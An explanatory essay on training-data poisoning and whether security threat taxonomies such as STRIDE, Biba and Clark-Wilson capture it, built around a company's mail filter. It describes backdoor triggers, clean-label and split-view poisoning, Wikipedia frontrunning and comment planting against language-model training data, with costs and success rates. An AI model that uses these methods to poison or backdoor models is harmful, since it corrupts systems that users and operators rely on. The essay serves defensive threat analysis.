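# Training-Data Poisoning in Security Threat Taxonomies: Tampering, Silent Errors and Delayed Effects

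## Training data, poisoning and threat modelling

In training-data poisoning, an attacker inserts, changes or removes some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned models that handle images, speech, text and malware.

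Security engineers had categories for attacks on data long before most of them had to protect a training set. A set of such categories is called a threat taxonomy. Microsoft's STRIDE is a widely used one, and its six letters stand for six kinds of threat. Engineers usually classify training-data poisoning as tampering, the T in STRIDE, although that category was written with stored files and network traffic in mind.

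### How a mail filter learns

Imagine a company that runs its own mail filter. The filter contains a model, which is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. The function takes a message and returns a verdict: spam or legitimate. No programmer writes the rule that connects the two. The company collects training examples, each consisting of a message and a label (the correct verdict), and a training program searches for parameters that reproduce those labels as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with a loss function L, which returns a small number when verdict and label agree and a larger one when they don't. Write x₁ to xₙ for the messages, y₁ to yₙ for their labels, and f for the model with parameters θ. Training then looks for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

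(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + L(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Each example adds one term to the sum, and the term contains no record of who supplied the example. An attacker's message therefore affects the parameters in the same way as a genuine one.

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so the company also keeps a test set, a collection of labelled messages that the training program never sees. If the new model does well enough on the test set, the company releases it to sort real mail. Spammers and customers change their wording over time, so the model becomes less accurate, and the company periodically retrains it on newer examples, tests it and releases it again. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out that this routine assumes the training data represent what the model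 will meet later, and poisoning deliberately violates that assumption.

The survey also distinguishes three ways of obtaining a model. An organisation can train one from scratch on data it has gathered. It can download a finished model and adjust only part of it on its own data (fine-tuning). Or it can give its data to an outside firm and get a trained model back. The company in the example trains from scratch, so it is exposed mainly through its data.

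### What poisoning does to the model

The effect of poisoning is easy to calculate for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter popular in the 2000s, because its parameters are little more than word counts. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it experimentally in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). For each word, the filter computes a raw score, s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate messages containing it. If a training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones, the word scores 0.09, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. Adding 100 spam messages that all contain "invoice" raises the score to 0.52, and the word no longer suggests that a message is legitimate. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the most significant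 ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate if the result is up to 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it is in between.

Cinà and colleagues classify data poisoning by the attacker's goal. The goal of indiscriminate poisoning is to make the model perform worse on inputs in general. Nelson and colleagues did this to the spam filter SpamBayes by filling spam messages with ordinary vocabulary. After they added 101 attack messages to 10,000 training messages, about 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it. The percentage makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the entire original training set. Modern filters also do not rely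 on word counts alone. The result is therefore evidence that poisoning a small share of the examples can be enough, but it is a poor guide to how small that share would be today.

Targeted poisoning aims to change how a model handles a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends a customer spam containing a rival's name and products, so that the customer's filter will send the rival's bid to the spam folder but still deliver other mail. An attacker who knew the wording of the bid well could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

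A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker supplies training examples that pair the trigger with the verdict the attacker wants, and the model learns the association. In the mail filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a signature line, and the filter would learn to let through any message containing it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of attack is peculiar in requiring the attacker to act twice, once on the training data and again on the later input, which must carry the trigger.

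An attacker can pursue any of these aims with clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still carries a label that looks correct. This matters wherever someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classification, where anybody may submit a file to a shared platform but the file is labelled using anti-virus signatures and other external methods. The attack on SpamBayes also fits the definition. Its messages were spam and entered the training set labelled as spam, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing to correct.

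In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, or the updates to them, without going through the training data. Vassilev and colleagues find it mostly in federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send parameter updates to a central server, and in the supply chain, where a supplier delivers a model with malicious functions already in it. At the mail company, an intruder who overwrites the finished model file commits model poisoning. Slipping messages into next week's training set would be training-data poisoning.

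It is harder to establish how often anyone poisons training data outside a laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they also cite work in which an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. Spam filters are unusually exposed because strangers write much of what they learn from. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, then head of anti-abuse research at Google, described groups of spammers who reported masses of their own spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not quantify how far any of them shifted the filter. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues list include Gmail, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.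 In all of them, the attackers acted after the system's first release and relied on it to keep learning from new data.

### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling is the methodical review of a system's design for ways an attacker could abuse it, ideally before it is built. Engineers list what is worth protecting, draw how data move, ask what could go wrong at each point, and decide what to do about it. *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, Microsoft's current guidance, lists "machine learning models and training data" among the assets to protect, along with credit card data and military secrets.

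Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, an introduction to STRIDE by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security specialists, builds the diagram from interactors (people and outside systems that supply or receive data), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (arrows along which data travel between the other elements). It also includes trust boundaries, which are lines where data pass between parts that the designers trust differently, such as the public internet and a private network. Hernan and colleagues call the trust boundary perhaps the most subjective part of the drawing. Microsoft advises that data crossing one may need to be treated as untrusted until something has validated them.

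Once they have the diagram, engineers ask which STRIDE threats apply to each element. The table summarizes Microsoft's categories and gives the security property that Hernan and colleagues pair with each one.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changes data without authorisation | Integrity |
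| Repudiation | Does something and then denies it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Exposes data to people with no right to see them | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads a system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains permissions the attacker should not have | Authorisation |

In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, all six STRIDE threats apply to processes, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. A training set is a data store, so any threat to it has to be classed as one of those three. Microsoft recommends STRIDE to beginners so that they don't forget a whole class of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will reveal.

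Three of the properties in the table are older than STRIDE and appear in nearly every security document. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can get at the data. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as only appropriate people changing data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, defines it as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means that a system is ready when needed and performs acceptably. The requirement of acceptable performance explains why Vassilev and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning an availability attack, since the poisoned filter keeps running but is useless.

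Security documents also classify data by whether they are being stored, moved or processed. TechTarget, a technology publisher, defines data at rest as data in storage that nobody is accessing, data in transit as data moving within or between computer systems, and data in use as data that a program is currently processing. NIST (2024), in its general *Cybersecurity Framework*, asks organisations to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data in all three states. A single training message passes through all three in a week, as it travels over the network, is stored on a disk and is then held in memory while the training program processes it.

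### The mail filter as a data flow diagram

The company retrains its filter every week on 100,000 messages from three sources. The first is its archive of old mail, which its staff have labelled. The second is a public collection of sample messages on the web. The company keeps a list of their addresses, and a program fetches whatever is there at the time. The third is its users, who press a button to report spam or a message the filter has wrongly caught. The company keeps another 10,000 labelled messages from the archive out of training as a test set. Weekly retraining is realistic, since Nelson and colleagues assumed the same for an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail.

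The diagram has four interactors: the outsiders who send mail, the operators of the websites on the list, the users, and the staff who label the archive. A fetching program takes the address list from its data store, requests each page and saves the results. An intake program receives the users' reports. A third program combines the saved pages and the reports with messages from the archive and writes the training set, a single data store of 100,000 labelled messages. The training program reads that store and writes a model file. The testing program runs the model on the 10,000 test messages and, if the score is high enough, passes the file to the live filter, which sorts incoming mail into inboxes and spam folders. Two arrows lead back from the filter, one to the archive, where staff will label some of the delivered mail, and one to the users, who see the sorted mail and send new reports.

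Trust boundaries cross this drawing in three places: between the websites and the fetching program, between the users and the intake program, and between outside senders and the live filter. The address list lies inside the company's boundary and the pages lie outside it, so the company controls which addresses it fetches from but not what the pages contain. The archive appears on the drawing as an internal store, yet outsiders wrote most of its messages, which crossed the boundary when they arrived. Hernan and colleagues warn designers against data that seem to come from nowhere, as the archive's messages would if the drawing left out their senders. The company cannot simply block what strangers send, because a filter cannot learn to recognise their spam if it never receives any.

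The flow from the training set to the training program lies wholly inside the boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar flow in their example of a sales database. A strict theorist would ignore it because the designers trust both ends, but a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. They resolve this by examining the more exposed flows first. That order is sensible for ordinary data, but a poisoned message does nothing at the boundary where it enters and takes effect at this inner step, which is near the bottom of the method's priorities.

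An engineer who applies STRIDE to a system diagram will write "tampering" next to the training set. The word fits an intruder who breaks into the archive and edits messages. It fits less obviously when a user with a valid account sends a thousand false reports through the company's own report button, or when a website owner changes their own page. Official guidance mostly ignores this difference. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) places protecting data from tampering at the stage where an organisation builds and uses its model, and names maliciously modified data as a risk at that stage. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, lists poisoning as a concern for data at rest, in transit and in use. For data at rest, it treats the remedies as the same ones that protect other software, such as encryption and backups. This leaves open whether "tampering" covers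 all poisoning or only the forms that resemble a break-in.

The other question is how the taxonomies treat an attack that causes no visible error. On the day after the attack, the training run finishes normally, the model passes its test and mail still arrives, but one supplier's invoices go to the spam folder. Many of the threats that engineers built these taxonomies for leave visible signs, such as a crashed server or a file that no longer matches its backup.

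## What the tampering category covers

STRIDE began as a memo to Microsoft's product teams in April 1999. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, dates the company's documented threat modelling from that year. The memo appeared in an internal journal, Interface, and according to Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read it for more than a decade. Engineers outside the company therefore learned the tampering category from later, shorter definitions, which leave out parts of the original that matter for poisoning.

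### The memo of 1999

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, define tampering as "modifying system or user data with or without detection". They give four cases: an unauthorised change to stored or in-transit information, the formatting of a hard disk, an undetectable packet an intruder adds to network traffic, and an undetectable change to a sensitive file. Formatting a disk removes data, and an extra packet leaves the genuine packets unchanged, so "modifying" includes removing and adding data. An attacker can also do both to a training set.

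They then list features that tampering threats have in common. One is the modification of data that should not be accessible, which describes a break-in. Another is "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly", which requires no break-in. A program that is permitted to write to a file does the writing, and the attacker only influences what it writes. At the mail company, the program that assembles the training set is such a trusted entity.

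The memo's detailed examples are narrower. Kohnfelder and Garg pair each with the vulnerability that makes it possible: unprotected data on the wire, missing access checks, susceptibility to Trojans, or programming errors such as division by zero. A division by zero needs no attacker, which fits their definition of a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect. But every vulnerability listed is a defect or a missing check, and none of the examples involves a program that works as intended and still ends up with bad data.

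The word "poisoning" appears in the memo under spoofing. It refers to planting false entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Kohnfelder and Garg attribute this to untrusted updates to the DNS database, which sounds like tampering. They probably classified it by its result, since a false entry lets one machine pass for another.

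Poisoning that goes unnoticed can still count as tampering. The 1999 definition includes changes made "without detection", and two of its four cases are described as undetectable. The category is often misread as covering only attacks that leave traces.

The memo describes a silent change to a file, however, and somebody with a good copy could still find it by comparing the two. A poisoned mail filter can also give wrong verdicts without raising an error, which Kohnfelder and Garg do not discuss. Some other fields do make warnings part of integrity. For positioning, navigation and timing services, NIST's glossary defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the correctness of the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time. By that standard, a filter that misfiles invoices without warning lacks integrity even if nobody has changed its data.

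### Later definitions

Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* (2005) defines tampering as "the malicious modification of data". Its examples are unauthorised changes to persistent data, such as a database, and changes to data flowing between two computers over an open network. Microsoft's current documentation for its Threat Modeling Tool uses the same wording. The definition no longer includes accidents, the phrase about detection, or the trusted entity that an attacker induces to write. A reader who knows only this version will think of tampering as an intruder changing a database or network traffic.

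In 2007 Shostack, who helped Microsoft's teams with threat modelling, published the chart he used to teach them. It defines tampering as "modifying data or code" and gives as examples a program library on a disk and a packet on a local network. Including code is useful for machine learning because a model's parameters are stored as data but determine what a program does. An intruder who overwrites the model file is tampering whether the file is treated as data or as code.

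NIST's glossary defines *tampering* more broadly, as any intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. Someone who shifts the mail filter's verdicts has modified its intended behaviour, even if every stored message is unchanged. The act must still be unauthorised, so it is unclear whether the definition covers a person who used only the access the company gave them.

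### STRIDE-per-element and the threat trees

Microsoft's teams at first went through their diagrams and asked what the spoofing or tampering threat to each part might be. Larry Osterman, a Microsoft engineer, recalls in *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* that this was too ad hoc. The company then decided in advance which categories apply to which elements and called the method STRIDE-per-element. Hernan and colleagues use the same scheme. STRIDE-per-element never lists tampering for interactors because, Osterman explains, an interactor could be anything, including a human being, so tampering with one makes little sense.

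Analysts using this method therefore don't ask what happens inside the websites on the mail company's address list. If a site's owner rewrites a page, the analysts can record the effect only as tampering with the flow that carries the page or the store that holds it.

In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, Osterman favours the method mainly because people with little training can use it to produce competent threat models. This mattered at Microsoft because everyone on a development team took part. The disadvantage is that even a tiny diagram yields at least 18 threats, many of them meaningless, and the real work is analysing each one.

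Threat trees help with that analysis. The root of a tree is the attacker's goal, such as tampering with a data store, and the branches are ways to achieve it. With rare exceptions, an attacker who succeeds on any one branch reaches the goal. Hernan and colleagues recommend the trees in Howard and Lipner's *The Security Development Lifecycle* (2006) because engineers can turn each branch into a question about their own system. Shostack builds on the same trees in *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014).

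Shostack's tree for data stores includes these branches:

- The store has no protection, like a wiki that anybody can edit.
- The access rules let people with a questionable justification change the data.
- The attacker disables the program that checks integrity, or corrupts the database it relies on.
- The attacker cannot write to the store, but another program can do so on their behalf.
- The store fills up and then discards new data or overwrites old data.

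The tree for data flows covers messages and channels with weak or no protection, and messages that an attacker replays or reorders. It also has a branch called upstream insertion, in which the attacker gets one end of the flow to insert the data the attacker wants, rather than tampering with the flow directly.

Upstream insertion and writing through another program both restore the case, found in the 1999 memo but dropped from the 2005 definition, where a trusted program does the writing. For a message without integrity protection, Shostack recommends adding integrity controls. For upstream insertion, he recommends validating what comes in, and for writing through another program, he tells developers to understand the data they write on behalf of other processes. A company that works from the short definition will look for an intruder, while one that works through the trees will also examine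 its own intake program.

The category's borders are not sharp. In September 2007 Larry Osterman of Microsoft, where STRIDE was developed, warned that it "is not a rigorous classification mechanism" because the categories overlap. An attacker who gains extra privileges, for example, can use them to tamper with data. Osterman's colleague David LeBlanc had already written that STRIDE lacked academic rigour and that one elevation of privilege could imply all five other categories. Both still found it useful. In Hernan and colleagues' example of a sales database, an attacker removes a salesperson's computer from a list. They note that this could count as denial of service, but they call it tampering and advise readers not to worry too much about the terminology.

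That advice is sound when engineers examine each threat individually. But Osterman also explains that each category has its own mitigations, so an engineer who has classified a threat should know how to deal with it. The label therefore matters, because an engineer who classifies poisoning as tampering will use the usual protections against tampering, which work only under certain conditions.

### The four working parts of tampering

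Tampering, as these sources describe it, has four parts: an object, such as a file, a packet or a database; a change to that object; the lack of authority of the person behind the change; and a reference state, which is a version of the object that can be used to check for the change. The definitions seldom mention the reference state, but nobody can establish that data have changed without one. Hashes, signatures and access rules each rely on a different selection of these parts.

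A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two different files that produce the same number. Suppose the mail company finishes assembling its training set, D, on Monday. It computes the hash h = H(D) and stores h on a separate machine. On Tuesday, just before training, it hashes the file then on the disk, D′, and checks whether H(D′) = h. If an intruder has altered even one character overnight, the hashes will differ.

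The object here is the exact sequence of bytes in the file, and the reference state is Monday's version. The calculation ignores whether a change was authorized, so a correction by the company's own staff causes the same mismatch as an intruder's edit. A person must decide whether the new version is legitimate and whether to store a new hash for it. The check also doesn't recover the old file. IBM's *Data integrity* explains that an integrity service aims only to detect modification. If a poisoned message was already in the file on Monday, it is part of the reference state and causes no mismatch.

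A digital signature adds authority. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. When a member of staff approves the labelled archive, the signing program combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. The training program later uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. If it does, the holder of the private key signed the file, and the file has not changed since. Authority here means possession of the key, so the check does not show whether the signer read the messages or labelled them correctly.

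A signature also does not limit how many times the same data can arrive. Hernan and colleagues imagine two salesmen competing for a trip to Hawaii, one of whom submits his valid sales figures twice. Both copies would pass a signature check. In a training set, a signed spam report that enters a thousand times adds a thousand terms to the sum that the training program minimises. Hernan and colleagues suggest time stamps and counters as defences, which extend protection from a single message to a sequence of messages.

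An access rule takes effect before any change happens. When a program tries to write to a file, the operating system checks whether the program's account has permission to write there, then allows or refuses the request. This check uses the object, the kind of change and the authority. It needs no reference state because it doesn't compare two versions. It also doesn't examine the content, so if the intake program is allowed to add reports to a store, it can add any report.

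The sources disagree most about what makes a change authorised. Microsoft's current guidance describes tampering as unauthorised data modification, which can be judged by an access rule. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data being changed only in appropriate ways by appropriate people, and they warn that a database's attackers may be insiders who need access to it for their jobs. Kohnfelder and Garg put the rogue administrator, who already has every permission, on a separate list of threats that software cannot completely address. A person with a valid account can tamper with the data that account may change only if authority means permission to write for the intended purpose, rather than simply permission to write. Ordinary access rules do not record purposes.

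### Biba: low-trust sources and high-trust data

Two theories of integrity that predate STRIDE give less weight to the individual's permission. One concerns how far an organisation trusts the source of its data, and the other concerns whether the data are true.

Kenneth Biba developed the first for the US Air Force in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, and Biba wanted equally strict rules against sabotage. He starts from a dictionary definition of integrity as "entire correspondence with an original condition", and stresses that this implies nothing about the quality of the original. A program has integrity if it keeps performing as its creator intended, and he assumes that somebody has initially verified that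 it performs properly. Weekly retraining undermines this assumption because each week brings a new training set, and unless someone has examined it, the company has no verified original to preserve.

Biba separates direct threats, such as writing into a protected database, from indirect ones, in which a program relies on data or procedures that a malicious party has supplied. He compares a direct threat to assaulting someone with a knife, and an indirect one to using "poison covertly placed in food". One defence he mentions is to keep people who might commit assault from working as cooks or servers.

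In a computer, he does this with integrity levels. Every program and every stored object has a level, written here as I(x) for a program or object x. Under his strict integrity policy, a program p may read an object a only if I(p) ≤ I(a), and may modify an object b only if I(b) ≤ I(p). If p reads a and then writes b, it follows that

I(b) ≤ I(p) ≤ I(a)

so b cannot rank above a. The same reasoning applies to each further step, and no series of programs, however long, can carry information from a lower level to a higher one.

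Suppose the mail company assigns level 1 to strangers' messages and level 3 to the model file, on which everybody's mail depends. The training program must read the messages, so its level can be at most 1, but it must also write the model file, so its level must be at least 3. No level satisfies both conditions, so under the strict policy the company cannot train its filter on strangers' mail.

Biba also describes two less rigid policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted object it has read. One message from a stranger among the 100,000 would lower the training program to level 1, and it could no longer write the model file. Biba concedes that this policy shows "rather disagreeable behavior", because what a program reads can prevent it from finishing its own work. The ring policy restricts writing but not reading.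 The training program could stay at level 3, read everything and write the model, but it would have to validate what it read. The mail company's arrangement resembles the ring policy without the validation, since its training program only minimises an average.

Another variant records a "corruption level" for every object but enforces nothing. This level is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into the object. For the mail filter, it would be 1 every week, whether or not anybody had attacked. Biba notes that a detailed analysis of what each program did with the data could refine the figure. For a training set, that would require a much more detailed record of where each message came from and what the company did with it.

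Biba's rules place the violation at a different point than STRIDE does. The breach occurs when the company's own program reads a web page and lets it influence the higher-integrity model, whether or not the site's owner had the right to edit the page, and even when nobody is attacking. The rules show exactly where the company is exposed, but they cannot distinguish a poisoned training set from a clean one.

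### Clark and Wilson: internal consistency and the outside world

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a rival theory based on how businesses prevent fraud and error. It attracted enough interest for a three-day workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents. *Commercial Security*, on the University of Cambridge's computer science website, explains that the theory starts from the idea that a company's data are a model of some part of the company. For example, a stock list represents goods in a warehouse, which somebody can go and count.

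Clark and Wilson therefore distinguish two kinds of consistency. Data are internally consistent if they agree with one another, as when a set of accounts balances, and externally consistent if they agree with the world. A computer can check whether the accounts balance, but not whether the warehouse holds the goods they list. For external consistency, Clark and Wilson rely on periodic audits and on separation of duty. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the supplier, so a false record requires several people to conspire.

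They also allow untrusted data to become trusted, which Biba's strict policy forbids. Input from outside must pass through an approved procedure, which must either turn every possible input into a valid record or reject it. This suits the mail company better, because it could keep learning from strangers.

A training set's internal consistency is easy to check. The company can confirm that there are 100,000 records, that each has one message and one of two permitted labels, and that each came through one of its own programs. A poisoned set can pass all these checks. Checking external consistency requires a person to compare messages with their labels, which would expose a user who had reported genuine invoices as spam.

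An audit would not expose clean-label poisoning, such as the 100 extra spam messages containing "invoice" in the SpamBayes calculation. Each of those records is true, but together they overstate how often the word will occur in spam once the attacker stops sending it. The company cannot check that proportion the way it would check a stock list against a warehouse, because the mail it would need has not yet arrived.

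Clark and Wilson's approved procedure has a related problem with training data. A program can check a stock record largely without looking at other records, by confirming that the product exists and the quantity is a whole number. But the effect of a training message depends on the other 99,999 messages and on how the training program combines them. A procedure that examines messages one at a time can therefore approve every message in a set that together produces a poisoned model.

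## Which forms of poisoning count as tampering

Attackers can get poisoned examples into a training set by several routes, some of which fit the tampering category much better than others. The fit depends on whether someone changed existing data, whether that person lacked the authority to do so, and whether a comparison with a reference copy would reveal the change. The usual protections against tampering also depend on these conditions.

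### Break-ins and altered downloads

An intruder who breaks into the mail company's archive and relabels 500 genuine invoices as spam has changed existing data without permission. Machine learning adds no difficulty here, and comparing the file with a backup made before the break-in will reveal the change.

An attacker can also alter data in transit to the company, for instance by replacing a web page during download. The website still holds the correct page, so the company can detect the swap by comparing the two versions, provided it obtains the correct page or its hash over a channel the attacker doesn't control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) mentions interference with unencrypted traffic and break-ins at websites as ways to poison a dataset, but it studies two attacks that require neither.

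### Web addresses whose content changes

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. Sharing copies of the images is difficult because they would fill several hundred terabytes and because of privacy and copyright concerns, so users download them from the listed addresses. The image a user receives may differ from the one the maintainer saw at the same address when compiling the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

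The attacker doesn't have to hack anything, because people only lease domain names (the "example.com" part of an address). When the holder stops paying, someone else can register the name and serve any image from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million image addresses, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Even a new dataset is exposed. The list for COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains had lapsed by the day it was released.

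The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the list, but can work around this by replacing images whose captions already contain the target label. Carlini and colleagues did this in their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each of ten target labels. The model they trained on it then gave a chosen, unrelated image the wrong label in 60% of cases.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted the image requests, answering each with a "not found" error so that they didn't poison anyone else's data. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched for past attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they compared image content and found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator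 who returned advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. They therefore demonstrated split-view poisoning convincingly but found no sign that anyone had used it.

Whether existing data have changed depends on whether "data" means the list of addresses or the images at those addresses. The list is unchanged, so its hash still matches, but the images are different. Carlini and colleagues note that practitioners treat such a dataset as fixed, although only the addresses are. It is harder to judge whether the attacker had authority to make the change. The attacker has paid for the domain and may put anything on it, so the change breaks no access rule. The maintainer captioned a different image but never controlled the domain.

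Comparing each image with a hash the maintainer saved when compiling the list would reveal the swap, but hardly any maintainers had saved hashes. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, but three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release still lacked them. The comparison also flags many harmless changes, because websites resize, crop and re-encode their pictures. Of the images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched the 2018 originals. The search for attacks on the same dataset had found none, so nearly all of these mismatches were presumably harmless.

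Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy complained that the paper's attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. Both sides treated split-view poisoning as an ordinary integrity failure, in which nobody recorded a reference state although they could have. On that view, split-view poisoning is close to tampering, even though the attacker owns the website.

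### Edits and comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia forbids crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, from copying its live site. Instead, it publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and many developers train on these snapshots. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one shortly before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% for other languages. Blocks and limits on the number of edits would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures.

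A frontrunning attacker changes an existing Wikipedia article, which nearly anyone can edit. The software permits the edit but the community's rules against vandalism forbid it, so whether the edit is authorized depends on which of the two counts as the standard. Hashing the snapshot does not reveal the edit, because it is in the official copy and every user downloads the same bytes. Comparing the snapshot with the previous one would show the edit, but among a huge number of honest ones. A check for tampering normally compares data with an earlier, approved version, but here the most useful comparison is with a later version of the article, after editors have repaired it.

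Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a modern training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could reach the rest through comment sections. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training data, and simulated the comments rather than posting any on real sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the quality filters. An attempt on a random page would therefore succeed with a probability of

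0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An attacker who tried every page would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes, which is 0.067% of the training set they examined. The true rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

Planted text can get into a training set and still have little effect on the final model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of the training data raised the model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training on clean conversations, the poisoned model differed from an unpoisoned one by less than three percentage points.

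A commenter adds text to someone else's page through a form the owner has opened to the public. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing crawls of the same page and treating new user-written text as riskier. This comparison reveals every honest comment along with the malicious ones.

### New pages for crawlers to collect

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models by ordinary publishing. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The network consists of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, states that the network's operators almost certainly want to shape the answers of language models.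 The group's audit found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with further signs that models had taken it in.

The sites and their presence in a common source of training data are documented, but their effect on models is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from questioning chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not released all its questions or separated answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models.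 Fewer than 10% of the nearly 90,000 answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reports a far higher figure in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the relevant answers. The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. GDI asked only about topics that these sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. A chatbot that searches the web for that village will find little except the Russian version. Alyukov and colleagues also saw Pravda links almost exclusively in answers to very narrow questions, and they blame gaps in news coverage rather than manipulated training data.

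These studies measure chatbots' answers without separating what a model learned in training from what it found on the web while answering. Looking up a page doesn't change the training data, so the page's influence on the answer is not training-data poisoning. Counting links doesn't rule out poisoning, since a model can repeat training data without citing a source. The Pravda network is a real campaign, but its effect on training is unproven.

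The evidence is firmer for state media in general. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced Chinese state-coordinated news into open training data. Further training on this news made models more favourable to the Chinese government, according to Li, Haider and colleagues' summary in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Brandon Stewart, who worked on the state media study, said in a Princeton SPIA announcement (2026) that states' efforts to control discourse can influence language models "sometimes unintentionally". A newspaper written only for human readers may shift a model in the same way as a site built for crawlers, even though no one is attacking the model.

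The mix of sources can change even when nobody publishes anything new. Li and colleagues counted pages from state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in English web data used for training. Government-controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last sharp rise, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent outlets starting to block crawlers.

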